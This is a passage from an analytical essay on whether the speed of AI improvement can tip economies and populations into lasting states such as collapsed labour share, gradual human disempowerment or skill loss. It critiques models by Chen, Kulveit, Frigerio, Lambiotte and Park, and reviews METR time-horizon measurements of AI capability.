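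Whether the fall lasts depends on investment. More automation makes capital more profitable, which gives people a reason to build more of it. If they keep building until the return on capital is back at its original level, the wage ends at 8 whether automation took two years or thirty, though fast automation causes a deeper dip along the way.

Two things could change that conclusion, but neither depends on speed. If machines could do every task, the formula would no longer apply, and competition from machines would hold wages down. If capital can't grow, perhaps because energy or land is scarce, wages stay low. A critical rate would require some further feedback, such as a fall in wages that permanently reduces the investment or skill that recovery depends on.

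### A stress test of rapid adoption

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, includes a feedback of this kind. Firms replace workers with AI, workers lose income and spend less, and weaker sales push firms to cut costs by replacing more workers. The share of national income that goes to labour, $s_L$, follows

$$\frac{ds_L}{dt} = -d(t)\,f - \beta\pi + \rho.$$

Here $d(t)$ is the extent of adoption, $f$ is the direct replacement of labour, $\rho$ is the creation of new work for people, $\pi$ is the shortfall of demand below what firms expected, and $\beta$ is how strongly firms react to that shortfall. According to Chen, if AI capability grows faster than a critical rate, the labour share falls to zero in finite time unless the government steps in. With slower growth, the labour share settles at a lower level or doesn't fall at all.

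That would be a real case of speed producing a different destination, so it is worth checking the numbers. Without new work, Chen's formula for the critical growth rate is

$$g^* = \frac{1-\beta\bar{c}}{\beta\bar{c}}\,f',$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the share of labour income that people spend and $f'$ is the sensitivity of replacement to capability growth. The calibrated values are $\beta = 0.3$, $\bar{c} = 0.85$ and $f' = 0.15$, which give a critical growth rate of about 44 per cent a year. New work raises it slightly. But the paper's simulations use growth rates of 5, 20 and 40 per cent, and Chen describes the 40 per cent run as explosive, although it is below the threshold that the formula gives. The proof in the main text also seems to have a sign reversed, because as written it makes the labour share more stable when displacement is stronger. So the simulations may show that faster growth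 is worse, but the critical rate itself isn't established.

The three scenarios also differ only in how fast AI capability grows. All use the same adoption curve, which rises from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in just over two years. They therefore don't test the effect of diffusion speed, even though Chen calls it critical and expects slow adoption to give institutions time to absorb the change.

With 5 per cent growth, the labour share declines gradually, much as it has for decades. With 20 per cent growth and no policy response, consumption falls by 5 to 12 per cent over ten years, compared with 5 per cent in the American recession of 2007 to 2009. In 2,000 runs with randomly chosen parameters, the typical outcome was benign, but about 14 per cent of runs had a demand shortfall of more than 30 per cent. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so it isn't the probability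 of a crisis. Some of the model's assumptions are also deliberately harsh. Owners of capital spend only 15 per cent of their income, compared with empirical estimates of 30 to 40 per cent, and lower spending strengthens the spiral.

The most useful result for judging speed is that the crisis deepens roughly in proportion to the government's delay in responding, and deepens faster when transfers are small. In the 20 per cent scenario, a government that responds within six months, with a transfer rate of 10 per cent from capital to labour income, keeps the labour share above 40 per cent, down from 56 per cent at the start. With no response, the share falls towards zero. A slower technology would give a slow government more time to limit the damage.

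A permanent effect is harder to find in the equation. The feedback depends on demand falling below what firms expect, so once they expect weak demand, it no longer pushes them towards further replacement, even if demand stays low. Debt is a more plausible source of lasting harm. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is 50 per cent above their loan payments has about a 2 per cent chance of default, and a permanent 20 per cent loss of income raises this to 18 per cent. Families who lose their homes in a short crisis don't get them back when it ends. But a national crisis would require lasting income losses that hit many similar borrowers together, when lenders couldn't or wouldn't renegotiate. Chen cites Detroit, where house prices fell by 40 per cent as the car industry collapsed in the 2000s, as evidence that a severe regional shock need not spread.

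Existing wage evidence doesn't settle whether the spiral has begun. Across 22 broad occupation groups, those more exposed to AI had slower wage growth from 2019 to 2023, but they also had slower growth from 2015 to 2019, before generative AI. The difference between the two periods isn't statistically significant.

None of these models of work includes a loss of skill that makes people more dependent on AI, though such a loss is a more likely source of two stable states. The models support the claim that fast adoption makes the transition worse, but give little support to the claim that it changes where the economy ends up.

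### Slow change to the same place

Some researchers think that worrying about speed misses the main danger. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that incremental improvements in AI could be enough to make people permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.

The argument starts with why these systems serve people at all. They do so partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because governments and firms need people to work, pay taxes and fight. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century. If AI replaces most human labour, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

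Competition drives the change at every step. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't, so if one firm refuses to take part, another does so instead. Changes in one area then weaken safeguards in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence the politicians and media that might have restrained them.

In tipping terms, this resembles a driver that passes a fold and stays past it. The driver is how replaceable people are, and slower AI progress delays the outcome but doesn't prevent it. But Kulveit and colleagues don't present a model with a fold, and their argument doesn't depend on one. Human influence could decline smoothly, with a single stable state that moves as AI improves. The decline would still be permanent if it removed the income, votes and bargaining power people would need to reverse it.

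*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) gives a narrower example of a slow and lasting loss. It models a country that imports its AI and pays licence fees to foreign owners, who gradually buy up the country's capital. They reach about 70 per cent of it in the standard case, and almost all of it if the fees rise with automation. A tax collected where the AI is used captures the fees, which taxes on companies or robots mostly miss. The result depends mainly on the size of the fees and on what the government taxes, so a slow start does not by itself protect the country.

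Speed plays some part in the gradual account. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to develop faster than regulators can adapt, leaving human workers subject to taxes and labour law while their AI competitors face few equivalent costs, which gives firms a further reason to replace people. They also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI might soon replace, which makes replacement more likely. This could produce two stable states, one in which people keep training because employers need them, and another in which people have stopped training and employers no longer need them. If so, how fast expectations change could matter a great deal.

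### Does more time help?

Even if the point of no return is a fixed level of AI use, speed can matter because slow change leaves time to notice the problem and act. Suppose warning signs appear when AI does 30 per cent of some kind of work, the loss becomes irreversible at 60 per cent, and an effective response takes ten years. The response succeeds if AI's share grows by less than 3 percentage points a year, which makes 3 points a year the critical speed.

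Kulveit and colleagues would say that people's ability to respond also shrinks as AI's share grows. If that ability falls steadily from full strength at 30 per cent to nothing at 60, the response proceeds at half strength on average, so the critical speed drops to 1.5 points a year. This weakens the reply but doesn't defeat it, because slower change still leaves more time for useful work. That time is worthless only if nobody uses it, either because the ability to respond has gone before the warning comes or because everyone has a reason to leave the work to others.

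The dispute is therefore about whether people would act. Jedlička (2026) thinks they would. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. He objects that their societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, while real ones contain unions, political movements and people who dislike being replaced. He takes an image from the history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people still decide whether to go through it.

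The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They doubt this would be enough, since economic pressure would also affect the politics and culture through which people resist. The two sides disagree about which force is stronger, and neither measures it. Jedlička describes his historical comparisons as mainly heuristic, and they are better evidence that resistance occurs than that it succeeds.

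He expects opposition to bring serious conflict, and he thinks the belief that transformative AI is coming could itself cause a sudden social break. He compares this to a bank run, where customers' fear of a collapse is enough to cause one. A change in expectations could then trigger a fast shift even if the technology itself is slow.

Slow change can also hide the danger. Kasirzadeh's scenario uses the image of a frog in gradually heated water. If people react to sudden changes and overlook gradual ones, a slower rise in AI's share might delay the warning, for example until the share reaches 50 per cent instead of 30. In the earlier example, that delay would cut the critical speed at full strength from 3 points a year to 1. Slower change is therefore safer only if people monitor AI's share as well as the news.

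### Systems that can see ahead

Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues (2020) argue in *Social tipping processes for sustainability* that the most important difference between social and natural tipping is that people, unlike a reef in a warming sea, can plan, pursue goals and deliberately change their surroundings. They draw on the literature and a 2018 workshop with experts from the climate and social sciences. People can also create new organisations and new connections between them, while a model such as the network of Vasconcelos and colleagues has a fixed membership.

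So a society's adaptation rate isn't constant, and an estimate from ordinary times may be too low for an emergency. In the example with an adaptation rate of 0.5 and a rate of change of 0.6, doubling the adaptation rate in time would hold the gap at 0.6 and prevent the collapse. People have two and a half years to do this if they start when the gap is 0.5, but less than ten months if they wait until it is 0.9, before the gap passes 1.

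It may also be too high. Winkelmann and colleagues say that people have generally been poor at using foresight to shape the future, and that members of social networks often have conflicting and short-sighted interests. An industry that profits from a gap, for example, will try to keep it open.

The driver differs too. The model of Vasconcelos and colleagues defines outside conditions as ones the system can't affect. That is reasonable for a reef but much less so for a society developing AI, because governments can restrict the technology and investors can stop funding it. In Epoch AI's simulation, AI progress depends on investment, which depends on economic output, so an economic collapse caused by AI would slow AI progress. Treating the driver as external is more reasonable for a small country that buys AI from abroad.

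Foresight can speed up harmful changes as well as helpful ones. Because workers in Fan's analysis anticipate falling wages, much of the benefit from changing jobs arrives early. Kulveit and colleagues describe students and employers who also expect wages to fall and stop investing in skills that people still need. A calculation that leaves out expectations could therefore err in either direction, and the size of the error depends on how many people change jobs and how many stop training.

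## Testing models of AI adoption and skill loss

Skill loss could give a society two stable states under the same conditions. People who rely on AI practise less, so their unaided work gets worse and they have more reason to rely on AI, while people who keep practising stay good enough to manage without it. Several models from 2026 express this loop as equations, which can be used to calculate whether the speed of AI improvement can determine which state a population ends up in.

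### Imitation, eroding skill and crowding

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a population whose members do a task either alone or with AI. A person who works alone earns $b_h s$, where $s$ is their unaided skill, between 0 and 1, and $b_h$ is the value of fully skilled work. An AI user earns $b_a - cx$, whatever their skill. The driver is $b_a$, the benefit of AI, and $x$ is the share of people who use it. The constant $c$ measures crowding, which lowers the value of each AI-assisted output as more people use AI, because these outputs resemble one another.

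Each person occasionally compares their earnings with those of someone chosen at random. If the other person works differently, the first may copy them, and is more likely to do so if the other earns more. A few people also switch at random, at rate $m$. Skill rises towards 1 while a person works alone and falls towards a floor, $\eta$, while they use AI, both at rate $\varepsilon$.

If everyone's skill stays close to the average, two equations describe the population:

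$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(b_a - cx - b_h s) + m(1-2x), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = \varepsilon\,[1-(1-\eta)x - s].$$

When adoption holds steady, average skill settles at $1-(1-\eta)x$. The advantage of AI over unaided work is then $b_a - b_h + \Gamma x$, where

$$\Gamma = b_h(1-\eta) - c.$$

If $\Gamma$ is positive, the skill that people lose as AI spreads does more to attract new users than crowding does to put them off. Random switching works against this because it pulls the population towards an even split. Adoption $x$ is in balance when

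$$b_a = b_h - \Gamma x + m\,\frac{2x-1}{x(1-x)}.$$

Two stable states can exist only if this curve slopes downwards somewhere, so that one value of $b_a$ matches several values of $x$. This happens only if $\Gamma$ exceeds $m\,(1/x^2 + 1/(1-x)^2)$ at some $x$. This expression has a minimum of $8m$ at $x = 1/2$, so the condition for bistability is $\Gamma > 8m$.

In the main example, $b_h = 1$, $c = 0.25$, $\eta = 0$ and $m = 0.002$, so $\Gamma$ is 0.75, well above 0.016. The low-adoption state disappears at a fold when the benefit of AI rises to about 0.925, and the high-adoption state disappears at another when the benefit falls to about 0.325. At a benefit of 0.6, between the two folds, about 0.5 per cent of people use AI in the low state and more than 99 per cent do in the high state. If the benefit slowly rises past 0.925 and then returns to 0.6, nearly everyone continues to rely on AI.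 The shift reverses only if the benefit falls below 0.325.

With these parameters, only about 5 per cent of people use AI in the low state, even just short of the fold. A society where a quarter of people rely on AI has therefore left that state. However, Frigerio and colleagues also study crowding that is strong at low adoption and then levels off. In that case, the low state can be a mixture of people who use AI and people who don't, and the population can tip from there to near-complete reliance.

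### Lock-in or a divided population

In the two equations, everyone has the same skill. When Frigerio and colleagues simulated people with individual skills, the range of benefits that produced two stable states shrank from 0.325–0.925 to about 0.79–0.96. People who work alone are mostly people who have been practising, so they stay more skilled than average and have less reason to switch when average skill falls.

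The size of this effect depends on $\rho$, the rate at which skills adapt divided by the rate at which people change their way of working. The feedback from skill loss is divided by $1+\rho$. $\rho$ is about 0.7 times the typical time people keep to one way of working, divided by the half-life of an unpractised skill. Frigerio and colleagues take a half-life of about 50 days from a model by Krakauer. If people reconsider daily, $\rho$ is then about 0.014 and lock-in is nearly as strong as in the two equations. If their choices last several months, $\rho$ is around 1. In the main example, bistability disappears when $\rho$ reaches 2.76, which corresponds to choices that last about 200 days if the half-life is 50 days.

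People with such persistent habits would gradually split into skilled people who work alone and unskilled people who depend on AI, rather than face collective lock-in. A population that splits this way can have the same average skill as one that does not, so a survey of averages could miss the difference.

The simulations also show noise-induced tipping, in which the population jumps before the benefit reaches a fold. Frigerio and colleagues changed the benefit in steps of 0.0125 and recorded when populations of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 people jumped. Early jumps make the range with two stable states look narrower than it is, and the measured jumps moved towards the predicted folds as the population grew. A country of millions would therefore be very unlikely to jump early by chance alone, but the simulations don't include shared shocks, such as a sudden price cut.

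### How long an advantage of AI must last

Lambiotte independently developed a very similar model and focused on how a population returns to working without AI. In this model, the payoff from unaided work equals the person's skill, the minimum skill is zero, and skills may erode and recover at different rates.

Lambiotte first considers the model without crowding or random switching. A lone AI user among experts attracts imitators only if AI-assisted work has a higher payoff than expert work, so adoption starts at a benefit of 1. Reversing adoption requires a lower benefit, because someone who gives up AI in a population of AI users begins with almost no skill, regains it by practising and may return to AI at any time. The population returns to unaided work only if each such holdout converts more than one other person before going back to AI. This happens when the holdout's skill, averaged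 over the time they hold out, exceeds the payoff of AI-assisted work. At his standard rates, the benefit has to be below 0.32.

Doubling the speed of relearning makes return easier by raising the threshold for returning from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of erosion has no effect on this threshold, because the holdout has already lost almost all skill, but it moves the dividing line between the two stable states. At a benefit of 0.6, a population whose skills have adjusted to its behaviour tips towards full reliance above 71 per cent adoption when erosion is slow, 59 per cent when it is twice as fast and 48 per cent when it is four times as fast.

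To study a changing benefit, Lambiotte added random switching, with people choosing at random on 2 per cent of the occasions when they reconsider. The folds are then at benefits of 0.82 and 0.48. He raised the benefit steadily from 0.1 to 1.2 in simulations of 10,000 people. When the benefit rose by 0.0003 per time unit, half the population was using AI once it reached 0.86. When it rose by 0.01 per unit, half were using AI only at 1.11. The faster rise still tipped the population much sooner, after about 100 time units instead of about 2,500. This is rate-delayed tipping, in which a small group of early users needs time to grow after the old state has vanished. The return to low adoption was also delayed when the benefit was lowered, with adoption falling below half at 0.45 on the slow descent and 0.19 on the fast one.

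A second experiment tested a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices. Lambiotte started with low adoption at a benefit of 0.6, raised the benefit to 1.2 for different lengths of time, and then returned it to 0.6. He ran 20 simulations for each duration.

| Length of the boost | Runs that stayed at high adoption |
| --- | --- |
| 15 time units | none |
| 16 time units | 30% |
| 17 time units | all |

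Both states are stable at 0.6, so the result depends on whether the population crosses the basin boundary before the boost ends. The boost length needed for lock-in falls from about 37 time units at the slowest erosion rate he tried to 11 at the fastest. When choices are random on only 0.5 per cent of occasions, the required length rises to about 24 and varies more between runs, because adoption grows from a smaller group of early users.

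People in the model reconsider how they work once per time unit, on average. If a unit is a week, which Lambiotte offers only as an illustration, skills adapt over about five weeks and the critical boost lasts about four months. The fast rise from 0.1 to 1.2 takes about two years, an intermediate one at 0.003 per week takes seven years, and the slow one takes about 70 years. If people reconsider monthly, all these times are more than four times as long. The sharp change between 15 and 17 units also depends on everyone being alike and facing the same benefit, so it does not establish a safe length for a price promotion.

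Average skill was an incomplete guide to these outcomes. Lambiotte compared populations that all started with 70 per cent adoption and an average skill of 0.6. Some returned to unaided work and others ended with everyone using AI, depending on who had the skill. In this setting, a unit of skill held by someone working without AI had about three times the influence of a unit held by an AI user, whose skill was still eroding. Initial average skill predicted about 86 per cent of outcomes correctly, while a calculation that also followed each group's skill and its spread predicted about 97 per cent.

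The two models make different predictions about tools that keep people practising. Lambiotte expects such tools to slow erosion, which would leave the thresholds unchanged but mean that a boost must last longer to cause lock-in. In the model of Frigerio and colleagues, these tools raise the skill floor, and a high enough floor removes the second stable state. In the main example, the two equations require a floor of about 0.73, meaning that long-term AI users keep nearly three-quarters of full skill. Which prediction holds depends on whether users' skill eventually stops falling or only falls more slowly, and an experiment would have to follow users for a long time to find out.

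In Frigerio and colleagues' model, more varied AI output reduces crowding, so AI-assisted work remains attractive even when many people use it. In their example with individual skills, cutting the crowding strength from 0.25 to 0.10 moved the lower fold from 0.79 to 0.65 but barely changed the upper one. Greater variety therefore hardly affected when the population tipped, but it made the shift harder to reverse.

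### Can speed alone tip these populations?

The benefit passed the upper fold in all of Lambiotte's experiments, so none of them shows rate-induced tipping. The steady rises show only rate-delayed tipping, and the temporary boost is an overshoot of the fold. Rate-induced tipping would require a fast rise that tips the population without the benefit reaching the fold.

The two equations of Frigerio and colleagues rule this out for a population that starts in the low state. The argument is a new calculation from their equations, not a result that they report. It is easier to follow with lost skill, $\ell = 1 - s$, in place of skill:

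$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(b_a - b_h - cx + b_h \ell) + m(1-2x), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dt} = \varepsilon\,[(1-\eta)x - \ell].$$

Adoption speeds up when more skill has been lost or when the benefit is higher, and more adoption speeds up the loss of skill. Crowding only makes adoption slow its own growth, so these relationships still hold.

Suppose the benefit rises from 0.6 to 0.92, just short of the fold. Compare this population with a second one that has always had a benefit of 0.92 and rests in its low state, with about 3.7 per cent of people using AI. The first population starts with about 0.5 per cent using AI and less lost skill. To tip, it would first have to overtake the second in adoption or in lost skill. When it drew level in adoption, it would have no more lost skill and no higher benefit, so its adoption could grow no faster than the second population's, which is constant. The same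 reasoning applies to lost skill. Adoption therefore never passes 3.7 per cent, however fast the benefit rises.

This comparison works for any speed of skill loss and for any rise in the benefit that stays below the fold, even one that goes up and down on the way. It works because the low state and the dividing line move towards each other as the benefit rises, while the population lags behind the low state, on the safe side.

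The argument leaves out chance and shared shocks, and it covers only the equations in which everyone has average skill. When each person has their own skill level, a higher benefit keeps unskilled AI users from going back to unaided work. That raises the average skill of those still working without AI, which slightly slows adoption. Because this effect runs in the opposite direction, the comparison no longer proves anything, although Lambiotte's simulations show no sign of tipping below the fold.

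The starting point also matters, because speed alone can tip a population that is still recovering from an earlier shock. Suppose the shock has left 30 per cent of people using AI and average skill at 0.7. At a benefit of 0.6, the dividing line is at about 53 per cent adoption, so the population recovers. At 0.9, the line is at about 11 per cent, so the population tips. If the benefit rises slowly from 0.6 to 0.9, the population has time to recover first, but a fast rise tips it.

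### Adding a protective response that lags

Speed can also matter for a settled population if whatever protects it responds too slowly. For example, schools might do more of their teaching without AI as the tools improve, or employers might pay a growing premium for unaided skill. The next calculation is also new and uses an invented response.

Suppose the benefit of AI rises steadily from 0.6 at rate $r$, and a protective response gradually cancels the rise. Let $g$ be the part not yet cancelled, and suppose the response removes a fraction $\kappa$ of it per unit of time. People then behave as if the benefit were $0.6 + g$, and, as in the earlier model of institutions, this gap settles at $r/\kappa$. The fold at 0.925 is 0.325 above the starting point (it is a coincidence that the lower fold also lies at 0.325). If the rise goes on indefinitely, the critical rate is therefore

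$$r_c = 0.325\,\kappa.$$

At this speed, the benefit rises by the full safety margin in $1/\kappa$, the response lag. With a lag of five years, the population tips if the benefit rises by more than 0.065 a year, which is 6.5 per cent of the value of a fully skilled person's work.

This is rate-induced tipping in the strict sense, because at any fixed benefit the response would eventually catch up and the low-adoption state would be stable. Once the benefit stops rising and the response catches up, the effective benefit returns to 0.6. The high-adoption state also exists at that value, so people keep relying on AI even though the response that should have protected them is fully in place.

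As in the sliding valley, a small enough total rise (here up to 0.325) is safe at any speed. A larger but limited rise pushes the effective benefit to the fold only if it happens fast enough.

| Total rise in the benefit | Speed at which the effective benefit reaches the fold |
| --- | --- |
| 0.325 or less | never |
| 0.4 | $0.93\,\kappa$ |
| 0.6 | $0.43\,\kappa$ |
| 1 | $0.34\,\kappa$ |
| no limit | $0.325\,\kappa$ |

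The true critical rates for limited rises are somewhat higher than these, since a population can recover from a brief overshoot of the fold.

The result depends on how much of the rise in AI's benefit the protective response offsets. If it cancels only half of any rise, a total rise of more than 0.65 takes the population past the fold at any speed, so slowing down only delays the shift. Speed can determine whether the shift happens only for rises between 0.325 and 0.65. The case for a speed limit therefore requires evidence that a protective response exists, that it is strong enough to work in the end, and that it is slower than the rise in AI's benefit.

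### The same test on other models

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a more alarming conclusion with a similar loop. In their model, $H$ is human capability and $D$ is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\epsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\,[\gamma(K-H) + \delta D].$$

People learn at rate $\alpha$ by practising and forget at rate $\beta$ as they delegate. The small constant $\epsilon$ lets them relearn even after losing all their skill. Delegation grows when the AI's capability, $K$, exceeds their own, and social pressure, $\delta$, adds to it. Fully skilled people have a capability of 1. Full skill without delegation ($H=1$, $D=0$) and complete dependence are both stable for every $K$ below 1.

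Lost capability and delegation reinforce each other here too, so the comparison argument applies. The fully skilled state doesn't move as AI improves, so a population settled there can't fall behind it, and no speed of improvement below $K = 1$ can tip it.

Park and colleagues are best known for a lower threshold, at a $K$ of about 0.85, which comes from simulations of 100 people with random variation. Average capability was above 0.8 when $K$ was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. They attribute the difference between 0.85 and 1 to chance, which pushes people over the basin boundary before the boundary reaches the fully skilled state. This is noise-induced tipping, but random events can also protect people in this model. At a $K$ of 0.9, capability settled at 0.13 if AI always worked and at 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time, because the failures forced people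 to practise.

Park and colleagues also estimate $K$ by dividing AI benchmark scores by expert scores, and get 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023. They treat these values as upper bounds, and benchmarks don't measure how useful people find AI in their work. The estimate therefore doesn't show that society passed a tipping point in 2023.

The model by Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, has a single variable. It is $z$, the ability to explore and solve unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring:

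$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\, s\, z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho(1-s)z.$$

Here $s$ is the amount of exploration, not skill. The rate at which exploration rebuilds ability is $\eta$, the strength of increasing returns is $\gamma$, and the rate of decay is $\rho$. AI that supplies finished answers reduces $s$. Because $\gamma$ is greater than 1, people with little ability gain little from exploring, which creates a minimum level below which ability decays. In the illustrative example, ability starts at 0.95 and the minimum level is 0.05. At an AI intensity of 0.5, the stable level is 0.71 and the minimum is 0.29. The two levels meet at 0.5 when the intensity reaches about 0.58.

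If the intensity rises quickly but stays below 0.58, ability drifts down to its new stable level without approaching the minimum, so speed cannot tip it. A temporary period above 0.58 can cause a lasting collapse if it goes on long enough. With AI at full intensity, that takes about five time units according to the equation, where one unit is the time in which ability would fall by about 63 per cent without any exploration. Another reason for caution is that AI intensity is set from outside this model, so people don't respond to their own loss of ability by using AI more, as they do in the first two models.

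*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) describes a different kind of lock-in, with hospital doctors as the example. A doctor can use an AI scribe only to save time on notes, or also reorganise appointments around it. Reorganising is costly and pays off only if enough colleagues do the same. The model has two stable states, one in which every doctor reorganises and one in which every doctor uses the tool only for notes. The share of reorganising doctors that separates the two depends on costs, benefits and how much of the shared gain doctors expect to keep. For illustration, if the gains appear suddenly once effective adoption reaches 60 per cent, and a doctor who uses the tool only for notes counts as a fifth of a full adopter, half the doctors have to reorganise before the others want to follow.

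The two states stay at 0 and 100 per cent reorganisation as the tool improves, so a settled hospital doesn't lag behind its state even when the tool improves faster. Time matters because the cost of reorganising falls while adoption is above the threshold and stays down afterwards. A push towards reorganisation has to last long enough for the cost to fall. Shorter pushes fail but make the next attempt easier. The trap is shallow use, so slowing AI down would not by itself free a hospital from it.

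Frigerio and colleagues cite two other models with tipping points and hysteresis. Krakauer's model follows a single user whose competence and reliance on AI change together, and Solé and colleagues model AI use that spreads socially. Each would need its own test, and a model with a delayed protective link could give a different result.

### What experiments show about unaided skill

The evidence that AI can reduce unaided performance is stronger than the evidence that it creates two stable states. Frigerio and colleagues summarise randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI improved people's mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension while they had it, but could make them worse when they later worked alone. Park and colleagues report a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than a control group on an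 exam without it. Students did not show this deficit when they used a version that gave hints and withheld answers. In controlled experiments on decision-making, Gajos and Mamykina found that people learned from AI explanations if they had to reach the decision themselves, but learned less if AI recommended one.

These experiments mostly measure people's failure to learn a skill, while evidence on doctors and pilots comes closer to measuring the loss of an established one. Park and colleagues cite a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel. After 12 weeks of AI assistance, their detection rate without AI was 21 per cent lower in relative terms. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed. Park and colleagues also cite research in which 38 per cent of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of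 autopilots.

Park and colleagues turn each of these declines into a rate of forgetting, ranging from 0.047 per 90-minute lesson for the students to 0.002 per month for the pilots. They acknowledge that any smooth curve would fit equally well, because each rate comes from one decline over one period. The pilots' rate also relies on the large assumption that a 38 per cent failure rate means a 38 per cent loss of average skill.

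Even so, the spread shows that the calendar times in these models mean little at present. The endoscopists' rate of 0.02 per week implies a half-life of about 35 weeks, five times the 50 days that Frigerio and colleagues use. With that half-life, choices would have to last well over two years, instead of 200 days, before persistent habits removed the second stable state. In Lambiotte's weekly illustration, skills adapt in five weeks, while the endoscopists' rate implies about 50. At that rate, his formula for the critical boost gives about a year and a half instead of four months, although he did not test erosion this slow.

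Park and colleagues used the largest dataset, fitting their model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Scores declined more steeply in countries with more internet use, but internet use is a rough proxy for delegation to AI, and many other things affect school results. They also fitted only the equation for capability and treated delegation as an input, so the fit does not test whether lost capability makes people delegate more. Without that link, there is no second stable state. Park and colleagues accept that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the bistability or the threshold.

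Several other quantities in all these models are also unmeasured. No one has put the benefit of AI on the same scale as the value of unaided skill, so nobody knows how far any real population is from a fold. The strength of crowding, the rate of random switching, the tendency to copy higher earners and the speed of recovery after years of reliance are all assumed. Park and colleagues' claim that a society might need centuries to recover rests on an assumed value of 0.01 for $\epsilon$, the ability to relearn from almost nothing. In their sensitivity analysis, a value of 0.25 cut the recovery time from about 78 time units to 28.

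The people in the models by Frigerio and colleagues and by Lambiotte also don't look ahead. They copy whoever earns more, and may imitate an expert without noticing that they lack the expert's skill. Foresight could either slow or speed up the loss of skill.

One test needs only a single survey, provided that adoption and skills have settled. According to Frigerio and colleagues, the skill gap between people who work alone and people who use AI should equal the variance of skill divided by $(1-\eta)\,x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of people using AI and $\eta$ is the skill floor. If 40 per cent of people use AI and the variance of unaided skill is 0.06, the gap should be 0.25 if AI users eventually lose all their skill. A measured gap of 0.5 would point to a skill floor of 0.5. With a floor that low, lock-in would still be possible in the main example, where everyone has average skill. Testing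 for a rate effect would be harder, because researchers would have to give similar groups the same improvement in AI at different speeds, then check years later whether the groups' habits and skills differed.

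## Comparing the speed of AI diffusion with the speed of adaptation

AI models can improve quickly while few firms use them, and firms can use them every day without changing how they organise work. Improvement raises the benefit of using AI, which is the driver in the models of skill loss. Adoption and the organisation of work are part of the system's state in those models. The speeds of improvement, adoption and reorganisation differed widely in 2026, and the figures for adaptation are in yet other units.

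### How fast the models improve

The best-known measure of capability is the 50 per cent time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models and produced the study, later used a revised pool of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). With the old pool, the estimate for the same period was 109 days.

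The estimated doubling time is more robust than the estimated horizons. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but multiplying every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change it, and could arise if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

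A constant doubling time also does not necessarily mean constant progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

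In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier doubling time as four months and reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

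OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in the company's own research work, its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so if the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

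In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach a higher success rate of 80 per cent only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that the task length for 80 per cent success at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

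How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much work it takes to check its output. A researcher who can spot a bad result in a minute benefits from an agent that fails half the time, but a payroll department doesn't. This is one reason the time horizon doesn't measure the driver. METR (2026) explains that converting time horizons into research speed-up would require records of how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand.

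### How fast people and firms adopt them

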